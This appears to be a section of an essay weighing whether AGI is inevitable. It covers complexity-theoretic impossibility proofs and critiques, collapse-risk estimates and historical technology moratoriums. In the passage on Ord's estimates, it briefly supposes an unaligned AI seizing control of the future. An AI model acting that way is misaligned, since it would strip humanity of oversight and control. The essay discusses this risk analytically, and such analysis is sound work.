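The most rigorous attempt to prove AGI infeasible comes from cognitive science. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists. But it claims to prove that nobody can find that program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

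Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the size of the input. For an input of size 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps. A method that takes 2^*n* steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, needs about 10³⁰, and a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take 40,000 years to finish them. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that such differences matter to philosophical questions too, including whether machines can think.

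Van Rooij and her co-authors imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw samples of situations paired with the behaviour of people in them. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. Out of the set *B* of possible behaviours, some smaller set *B*ₛ is human-like in that situation. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, such that

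Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program behaves in a human-like way in a randomly drawn situation. On the right, the fraction is the score that random guessing would get, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. The margin may shrink as the length of the situation, *n*, grows, but no faster than 1/*n* raised to some fixed power. This is a very low bar. If half the possible behaviours count as human-like, *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², the program has to behave in a human-like way only 50.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia only has to find such a program with a probability that is not negligible.

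To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and her co-authors use another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gives you a source of examples, each a string of digits labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

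Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could feed it the labelled strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, as though the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour. You could run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best. That program would beat chance if a perfect short program existed, and could not otherwise, so you could tell from its score which case you were in. You would then have a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none. They therefore conclude that no fast learning method exists.

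They conclude from this that any AI people build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys" that look human only because people test them too gently. They also argue that engineers can't get around the problem by building the mind in parts. Making each mental capacity separately and joining them all up in a reasonable time would solve the whole problem, which is impossible under the theorem.

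### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and its conclusion. The informal description of Ingenia uses data on situations and human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour quickly might fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, so the contradiction would not arise. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, but ruling out AGI by learning would require showing that no fast method can learn from human behaviour.

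Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar. The output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to look random, is easy for a computer to sample but practically impossible to learn. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is also practically impossible to learn.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the proof to a different task. Every mathematical step still works if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard test of image recognition. But more than a decade ago, neural networks learned to label these photographs well. The same proof would even show that no computer can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

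According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has implied that the proof's restriction to sources a computer can sample efficiently is important. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, since such a source could also produce nonsense that no human would write. His critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

Repairing the proof would be hard. Someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, then show that no learning method suits it. Every learning method favours some patterns over others, and one that favours the right patterns can succeed where a blind search would fail. Convolutional networks, for example, learn well from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Another repair would focus on the hardest things people do, such as working through a complicated algorithm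 with pen and paper. But if the training data included the written steps, the task could become much easier to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim that a repair is impossible, or that he has proved AGI feasible.

Guerzhoy later added an argument from the origin of human beings. Intractability results of this kind depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Most computer scientists believe this, though nobody has proved it. A physical process on Earth did produce creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This counts against the view that no physical process could feasibly produce such creatures. It is a weaker objection to the argument by van Rooij and her co-authors, which concerns learning from samples of human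 behaviour, because evolution did not work that way.

Even if someone closed the gap, the theorem would have another limit. It describes how the resources needed for learning grow as situations become longer, but not how much is needed at any particular length. People deal with situations of limited length, and a method that becomes infeasible for much longer situations could still be practical for those.

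*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* argues that AI will not make it easy to settle important open questions in mathematics, because deciding whether a statement has a proof is extremely hard in general. That may well be true, but human mathematicians face the same difficulty and still settle some of those questions, so the argument doesn't show that AI can't do the same.

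Van Rooij and her co-authors have a fair point about the word "inevitable". They say that anyone who claims a search for AGI is bound to succeed needs to show that a workable method of search exists. Nobody has shown this. People have often found things without such a method, but that supports only the much weaker claim that AGI may be found.

### LeCun's objection to language models

Sceptics about AGI often cite Yann LeCun, who thinks that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. His objection is to that method, and his 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a different design for reaching the same goal. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions.

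Guerzhoy reads this as an argument about learning. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network could probably represent a world model, but it may not be able to learn one from text alone. If it can't, developers could train on video or a robot's experience, or replace the design. LeCun could be entirely right about language models and AGI could still arrive later or by another route. A ban on language models alone would not cover that route.

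### Predictions that recent results can test

Most claims of impossibility are hard to check, but Landgrebe and Smith made a testable prediction in October 2026. They wrote that machines will fail if evaluators use material withheld from training and keep renewing it, because machines cannot cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training data. Six weeks later Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the prediction, as worded, look wrong. An open problem is close to an ideal test because no solution existed that could have leaked into the training data.

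The proof does not refute a narrower version of Landgrebe and Smith's theory. Mathematics has fixed rules, and software can check whether each step is valid. A human mathematician also took part. The proof is therefore weak evidence about work in which circumstances keep changing and no program can check the answer, which is the kind of work the theory is mainly about.

They have a stronger case against benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Top models scored close to 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. SWE-bench Pro is a newer test that uses code unavailable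 to the public. Leading models scored only about 23 per cent on it at its release, when comparable models scored above 70 per cent on the older test.

Leaked answers make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes it look worse. SWE-bench Pro also has longer and harder problems, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, and the 23 per cent figure dates from 2025, several generations of models ago. They also accept that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence but don't show that it is impossible.

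Current systems also pose a problem for the Ingenia theorem. Van Rooij and her co-authors wrote that existing AIs fail even Ingenia's low standard, which requires only a slight advantage over guessing. But a language model predicting the next word of an unfamiliar text chooses among tens of thousands of candidates and is right far more often than a random guess would be. Defenders can answer that the standard applies only as situations become very long. In that case, we can infer little from it about systems that handle situations of the length people face.

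Their prediction that careful tests would show AI behaving differently from people has held up better. In Mollick's test, Fable 5.2 let a paper grow to 182 pages, which few human economists would do. But a system can behave strangely and still match people at their work, so the difference alone doesn't show that AGI can't be created.

The sceptical claims that have held up best are about how current systems learn. LeCun's comparison with teenage drivers and Bach's point about how much models have to read are both still valid. They give good reason to doubt that present methods alone will lead to AGI, but much weaker reason to think that no method ever will, especially as the brain shows that efficient learning is physically possible.

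The bare claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence also has not been refuted, since only the arrival of AGI could refute it. None of the arguments for it is close to a proof, but nobody has proved the opposite. Anyone who gives the claim at least a 5 per cent chance of being true cannot put the chance of AGI above 95 per cent, even if they are sure a ban would fail.

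## Whether civilisation will collapse first

Some people accept that AGI is possible but expect civilisation to collapse before anyone builds it. That would refute the claim that AGI is inevitable only if technological civilisation never recovered.

Human extinction would prevent AGI for good, but a collapse would not if the survivors' descendants rebuilt the chip industry, even a thousand years later, because the claim that AGI is inevitable has no deadline. Stagnation, in which people survive but their technology stops improving, would also prevent AGI only if it never ended. A temporary collapse might even make AGI more likely in the long run, because it would destroy treaties and inspectorates along with the data centres, and the society that recovered would have to agree on a ban again.

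### What forecasters estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), including a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. These are his own judgements, based on a survey of the whole range of risks. A review, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, quotes his warning that they show only "the right order of magnitude" and that each could easily be three times too low or too high. The reviewer thinks even that range is surprisingly narrow.

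More than half of Ord's total comes from AI. He gives "unaligned" AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and he mainly has in mind a system that seizes control of the future. AGI cannot destroy civilisation before anyone has built it, so this risk must be subtracted. That leaves about 7 per cent, or about 9 per cent if you add up his other categories one by one. He puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, unforeseen risks from human activity also at 1 in 30, and a mixed group that includes dystopias, nanotechnology and aliens at 1 in 50. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each. The unforeseen risks and the mixed group make up more than half of what remains, and there is very little evidence for either estimate.

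Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, doesn't quite fit the question either. It includes a dystopia that nobody can ever escape, but a permanent world dictatorship might keep its computers and build AGI.

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered a narrower question about the chances of catastrophe and human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers over four stages. Catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per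 cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the figures for AI, which make it possible to take out that risk here too.

| Estimate | Total | From AI | Remainder | Remainder per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 10% | 7–9% | about 0.1% |
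| Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | about 3% | about 0.04% |
| Tournament superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | about 0.6% | about 0.01% |

The subtraction is rough because the experts' 3 per cent for AI comes from AI specialists alone, while their total comes from experts in several fields. The organisers also asked for the total separately, and the superforecasters' medians for nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters add up to only about 0.09 per cent, so the superforecasters' remainder could be several times too high.

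*The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Ord's total as 16 times the superforecasters' and about 2.5 times the experts'. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since Ord's would include a war that left ten million people who could never rebuild industry and the tournament's would not. Such a war should count when judging whether AGI is inevitable, so the tournament figures are too low in this respect.

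Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar warns that this may show little about accuracy, since superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord thinks the risk from climate change has fallen since his book was published, because emissions are on a lower path than the worst scenarios assumed and climate scientists have narrowed the likely range of warming. He thinks nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, and he expects arsenals to grow, but he still knows of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with existing arsenals would lead to extinction. Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when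 the previous record was ten years, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

### Which would come first

Suppose the chance that civilisation permanently ends in any given year is *e*, the chance that someone builds AGI is *a*, and neither changes. If both are small, the chance that one or the other happens in a particular year is about *e* + *a*, and the end of civilisation accounts for *e* of that. If neither happens, the next year begins with the same odds. So the probability that the end comes first is

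*e* / (*e* + *a*).

With *e* at 0.1 per cent and *a* at 5 per cent, this is 0.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 2 per cent. If a ban cuts *a* to 0.2 per cent, it becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 33 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for the other two estimates of *e* and for a much tighter ban.

| Annual chance of a permanent end | No ban (*a* = 5%) | Ban (*a* = 0.2%) | Very tight ban (*a* = 0.02%) |
|---|---|---|---|
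| 0.1% | 2% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.04% | 0.8% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% | 33% |

Civilisation is equally fragile in every column, but collapse is more likely to come first in the right-hand columns because AGI takes much longer to arrive. Collapse before AGI is therefore a serious possibility only if something else, such as a ban, delays AGI for centuries. Someone who thinks bans are useless and AGI is close has little reason to expect collapse to come first.

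The argument that any fixed chance of breach eventually makes AGI certain holds only if civilisation lasts forever. If civilisation can end, the chance that anyone ever builds AGI levels off at *a* / (*e* + *a*), which is 67 per cent in the example with a 0.2 per cent breach rate.

Most of the 33 per cent chance that civilisation ends before AGI arrives lies in the distant future. With *e* at 0.1 per cent and *a* at 0.2 per cent, there is about a 9 per cent chance that civilisation ends first within a century, a 17 per cent chance that AGI comes first in that time, and a 74 per cent chance that neither happens. The rest of the 33 per cent depends on the rates staying the same for many centuries, and nobody can forecast them that far ahead. The result also varies widely within Ord's own margin of error. If *e* is three times lower, the 33 per cent falls to about 14, and if it is three times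 higher, it rises to 60.

The ban could also change *e*. Governments might make nuclear war more likely if they threatened war against anyone who broke the ban, but learning to cooperate on AI might also make it easier for them to control pathogens and warheads.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

The tournament forecasters thought a catastrophe much more likely than extinction. How much such a catastrophe adds to *e* depends on whether civilisation would recover from it.

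In research for the Forethought Foundation in 2020, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's systems for governing and for supplying food, water and power fail at once for more than six months. She considers disasters that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of humanity. The 90 per cent disaster also involves wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter. It initially leaves 800 million people alive, while the 99.99 per cent disaster leaves 800,000.

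Rodriguez expects some people to survive in all three cases. They could live on stored food and other goods for a "grace period" of perhaps one to ten years while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Many of today's subsistence farmers already know how. Survivors would probably fight over supplies until their numbers had fallen to a level the land could support. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only if the population falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

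Much of her confidence comes from the number of separate groups. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 people and the same odds, that chance is 45 per cent.

Rodriguez acknowledges that the groups would not be fully independent. If there were even a 1 per cent chance of a disease or a failed climate killing all of them together, the risk in the first example would be at least 1 in 100, more than 30 times higher. Her work is also a first attempt, and some sections are based on only a few hours of research. Still, the conclusion would hold despite quite large errors, because a few hundred people in one place might be enough to continue the species.

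But a few thousand fishing villages would not build AGI, and Rodriguez sets aside the possibility of long stagnation. William MacAskill discusses rebuilding in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and A Happier World summarises his chapter on collapse in a video script. According to that summary, a disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave 80 million people, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. The survivors would be much better placed than their Bronze Age ancestors because they would have tools, buildings, libraries and probably some engineers. A Happier World concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though it could take centuries.

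Historical examples give some reason to think civilisation would recover from a collapse. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans but did little to hold back the continent's development. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. The city of Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its ancient peak, but even a recovery that slow would only delay AGI. In each case, though, the rest of the world was still there. Hiroshima could get steel and doctors from elsewhere in Japan, but nobody could send help after a global collapse.

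*Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against assuming that civilisation would recover from a collapse. Populations do not automatically grow back, and technological progress depends partly on how many people there are. People have already burned the most accessible coal and oil, so a new industrial revolution could not follow the same route as the first. Charcoal might replace coal, but the author is unsure whether that would work. The Scientific Revolution may also have been luck that would not be repeated.

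The worry about fuel is the strongest of these, and MacAskill shares it. The worry about science is weaker, since survivors would not need to reinvent the scientific method if they could read about it. However, libraries decay, and few people have studied how to make an archive that readers could still understand after centuries of change in language and culture. AGI also requires more than an ordinary industrial revolution. A country could have railways and electric light and still be very far from making an H100, which depends on specialised suppliers in many countries.

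In a comment on the video script, Haydn Belfield summarised his chapter on recovery in the academic volume *How Worlds Collapse*. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or be permanent, but he doesn't rule out either. He thinks it is more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. Whether that world tried to build AGI would also depend on those systems.

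If recovery is likely, catastrophes add little to *e*. If one in ten of the catastrophes that superforecasters expect caused a global collapse, and one in ten of those collapses were permanent, that would add 0.09 percentage points to their 1 per cent estimate for extinction. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent. If half of those catastrophes caused a global collapse, and half of those collapses were permanent, that would add 5 points to the experts' estimate for extinction, nearly doubling it. The second set of assumptions seems too pessimistic to me to deserve much weight, given how many people Rodriguez expects to survive, but it isn't absurd, because nobody has seen a global collapse.

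### A shrinking population

Civilisation could also fade without any disaster. Spears and Geruso (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that birth rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster and to lower levels than most people realise. Spears told Life & Letters (2025) that the "big idea" of his book with Geruso is global depopulation, in which each generation is smaller than the last.

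A stable population needs about 2.1 children per woman. If women have 1.5 on average, each generation is roughly 71 per cent the size of the one before. At that rate, ten billion people would become about 340 million after ten generations, or some 300 years. *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a later version of the argument, similarly describes a decline to a few hundred million people over a few centuries. The population would take about a thousand years to fall to 80,000, the level at which Rodriguez begins to think extinction more likely than not.

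Research could stall long before that. The economist Charles Jones showed in 2022 that if new ideas come from people, a population that shrinks forever will produce only a finite number of ideas, and living standards will level off. If the population shrank by about 1.1 per cent a year, as in the example, all future research would equal about 90 years of research at today's pace (1 ÷ 0.011). In his chapter on stagnation, MacAskill describes a related danger, that humanity could get stuck at a level of technology advanced enough to destroy it.

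A smaller population would also find it harder to pay for large projects. *How do longtermists respond to “With a Whimper”* mentions this as one consequence of the projected decline, along with slower technological growth. Advanced chip factories have huge fixed costs, which are easier to cover when billions of people buy the chips. A few hundred million people might not be able to keep improving the chips. They might not be able to afford inspections to enforce a ban either, although there would be less to inspect.

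This decline is too slow to be much of an obstacle to AGI. Developers already have systems close to human level, and 90 years of research is a lot in a field that has moved as fast as AI. Today's models can also do some of the work of the missing researchers. Depopulation could prevent AGI only if a ban or an unexpected technical difficulty first delayed it for several generations.

The decline might not last, either. Karpf's *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* quotes Spears and Geruso calling their main claim "an if-then sentence". They are sure that the world will depopulate if average birth rates fall below two and stay there, but not completely sure that the rates will stay there. One reason for doubt is that birth rates differ between communities. If a community of one million people doubled every generation and kept its young members, it would number about a billion after ten generations.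 In practice, children from large families often adopt the habits of the surrounding society and have smaller families themselves. But depopulation would be permanent only if every community kept having too few children for as long as there were people.

### Disasters caused by AI short of AGI

AI weaker than AGI could cause civilisation to collapse before AGI is built. Ord says that language models may make it easier for people to learn how to engineer a pandemic. Very few people want to release an engineered pathogen, but the more people are able to, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. AI that has no aims of its own might also undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by helping one side find the other's hidden missiles.

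The tournament figures don't separate these dangers from those of AGI, but they suggest that the forecasters were thinking mostly about AGI when they considered extinction. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters answered a survey. Their median forecast in the tournament for extinction by AI before 2100 had been 0.225 per cent. When the survey asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median was 1 per cent. The superforecasters as a whole thought AI was more than five times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction (2.13 against 0.38 per cent), so they expected most AI catastrophes to leave plenty of people alive to react.

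Those people might decide to ban further development. The competing-rates formula gives a rough estimate of how much this possibility adds. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster bad enough, and clearly enough caused by AI, to make a ban politically possible. If the annual chance of AGI is 5 per cent, the probability that the disaster comes first is 1 ÷ 6, or 17 per cent. If half of such disasters led to a worldwide ban, the chance of a ban this way would be about 8 per cent, and the ban would still have to last.

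It is doubtful that a disaster would have that effect. Before Covid, Ord thought that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger. He now thinks such unity lasts a few months before people divide along the usual political lines. He also says that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory, and that if it did, one line of research may have killed more than 25 million people. Even so, scientists still make pathogens more dangerous to study them, much as before.

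An AI disaster might produce a stronger reaction if the cause were beyond dispute. Investigators could have records of what the system did and who was running it, whereas they never had comparable records for Covid. But governments might respond by building more powerful AI to defend themselves, especially if they blamed a hostile state or a terrorist group for misusing the technology.

A ban on AGI would not remove the danger from weaker models that are already public. If those models doubled the annual chance that civilisation ends permanently, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the chance that it ends before AGI arrives would rise from 2 to about 4 per cent without a ban. With a ban that keeps the annual chance of AGI at 0.2 per cent, it would rise from 33 to 50 per cent.

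## Technologies that people chose not to develop

Even if AGI is possible and civilisation lasts, nobody will build it unless someone wants to and isn't stopped. People who think AGI is inevitable often assume that someone will always build a technology if it is useful and possible. We can test that assumption against the history of abandoned and forbidden technologies, but only on a timescale of decades.

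### Moratoriums that ended and moratoriums that lasted

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who argues against a long pause, divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. He counts the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, among the short ones. The lasting ones include the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. He also includes the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which a treaty made permanent in 1963. However, the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the treaty still allowed underground tests, which weakens the example.

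Two things seem to have separated the groups. The worry about recombinant DNA was about safety, which experiments could settle, and many biologists were waiting to get back to work. The objection to cloning a person was partly moral, so no experiment could remove it, and few people were eager for the ban to end.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. In July 1974 leading researchers headed by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. Their colleagues appear to have complied, though no law required it.

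In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the work continued without the accidents people had feared. American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982, and recombinant DNA is now a routine technique.

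Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) counts this pause among its examples of restraint, and the Asilomar rules did forbid some experiments. But the researchers mainly gave up seven months of work that they expected to resume, which is weak evidence of whether people would give up a valuable technology for good.

### Cloned and edited babies

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Her makers put the nuclei of udder cells into eggs whose own nuclei they had removed, and got one lamb from 277 attempts. Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, dozens of other countries have banned it, and the UN adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has no federal statute on the subject, though some states do. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so the method can work in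 primates, but there is still no confirmed human clone.

People gave up very little by not cloning humans. Most infertile couples can use IVF or a donor. A government that wanted copies of its best soldiers would have to wait 18 years for them to grow up, and they might turn out quite different from the originals.

Thirty years without a known clone is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the annual chance of a breach were 1 per cent, thirty years without one would be 74 per cent likely, and if it were 0.1 per cent, 97 per cent likely. The record is therefore little help in distinguishing the two rates, which lead to very different outcomes over a thousand years. It does count against an annual chance of 10 per cent, which would make thirty years without a breach only 4 per cent likely, but this assumes that someone would have noticed a clone.

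The ban on heritable embryo editing has been broken at least once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. No inspector had stopped him, and the public found out only after the twins were born. He wanted recognition, so he would not have kept the work secret for long, but a clinic that only wanted paying customers might.

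He Jiankui edited babies despite the prohibitions, but the ban survived as a policy. He went to prison, most scientists condemned him, and the practice did not spread. Grace calls this a notable case because countries barely pursue a technology that could make them more competitive, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

The pressure on this ban is growing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as startups that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one founder, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to stop barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments.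 Newer editing methods are more accurate than the one He Jiankui used, though most scientists still think it is too early to make babies with them.

Preventive has raised $30 million and has considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that relays reports from *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Independent*. The company's founder says it has no current plans to implant edited embryos. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which parents travel to wherever the rules are loosest.

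Tie says the technology could help hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases, but many couples at risk can already use IVF, test the embryos and implant one without the mutation. If each embryo has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the disease, five embryos give a 97 per cent chance that at least one is free of it. This doesn't work for some couples. NPR interviewed a woman with a hereditary cancer syndrome who got one healthy embryo from several rounds of IVF and then miscarried. Testing also does much less for parents who want a cleverer or stronger child, an aim people discussed openly at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, according to Undark. If many parents came to want such children, the ban would be harder to keep.

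### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its key sugars are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so if it escaped from a laboratory it could cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems.

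Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) published a warning about them in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal, but changed their minds after studying the danger. The group thought making one was at least a decade away and would need large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates 10 to 30 years.

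Scientists who gave up the goal of making a living mirror cell have lost relatively little so far. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body does not easily break them down, but chemists can make these molecules without a mirror cell, so much of the useful work can continue.

Even so, Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the near-consensus against it would suggest. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a RAND report, says prevention is hard because the materials are available worldwide, there are few reliable warning signs, and some people may reject the scientists' concerns or hope for a weapon they can control. Containment could also become impossible as soon as someone first creates mirror life.

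This case shows that researchers will sometimes abandon one of their own goals before an accident forces them to. It doesn't test whether a ban would work, because the restraint has lasted only two years and nobody can build the technology yet.

### Nuclear power without a ban

The United States almost stopped building nuclear power stations, although it never banned them. Jeffrey Heninger's case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes how this happened. Local protesters defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and their movement grew into national organisations. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.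 American companies completed only two reactors begun in the decades after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

Heninger estimates what the United States gave up by going without new reactors. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of that came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and better rules made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the saving would be 800 million × $20, or $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent roughly 20,000 early deaths a year. But natural gas has taken over much of coal's share, and the direct saving nearly disappears if the nuclear plants replace gas instead. Having gas as a cheap substitute made it much easier to go without new reactors.

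Other writers put less weight on public opposition. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* mainly blames unfavourable economics and poor regulation. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton's *New Nuclear Responsibility* points to delays, cost overruns and lasting problems with safety and waste. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, thinks federal rules have been harsher on nuclear power than on gas for half a century. These explanations overlap, since stricter rules cause delays and delays raise costs. But if reactors would have been poor investments anyway, America gave up less by not building them than Heninger's figures suggest.

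The American slowdown may have held back the technology elsewhere too. Engineers usually learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them, and the slowdown gave them fewer chances to learn. Heninger thinks this is partly why countries that still build reactors rely on designs from before 1970. Engineers have improved those designs a good deal since. Construction costs rose in most countries after 1970, though not in South Korea. Still, France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, and China and India are building more. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that a rich country can turn away from a valuable technology, but it doesn't show that the whole world can.

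America's restraint on nuclear power may also be ending. President Trump ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025, and *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison, 2026) describes large technology companies turning to reactors to power their data centres. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, warn that loosening the rules for the sake of AI could expose the public to more radiation without a clear benefit. A restriction that had lasted for decades came under strong pressure once wealthy companies badly wanted the electricity.

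### AI Impacts' search for resisted temptations

Heninger's study is part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. A case qualifies only if someone had reason to expect substantial value from the technology and held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. A company that abandons a product because it would lose money does not qualify.

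Besides nuclear power, the group investigated geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its potential benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at $1–10 billion. Opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but ethics boards rarely allow them. The first one for a Covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

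Social norms strongly influenced all three cases, especially when regulators could enforce them. A drug company that secretly infected people would risk its existence as well as a fine. Regulators also tend to be blamed much more for approving something harmful than for blocking something good. A technology that nobody is allowed to use improves slowly, so it keeps looking expensive or unsafe.

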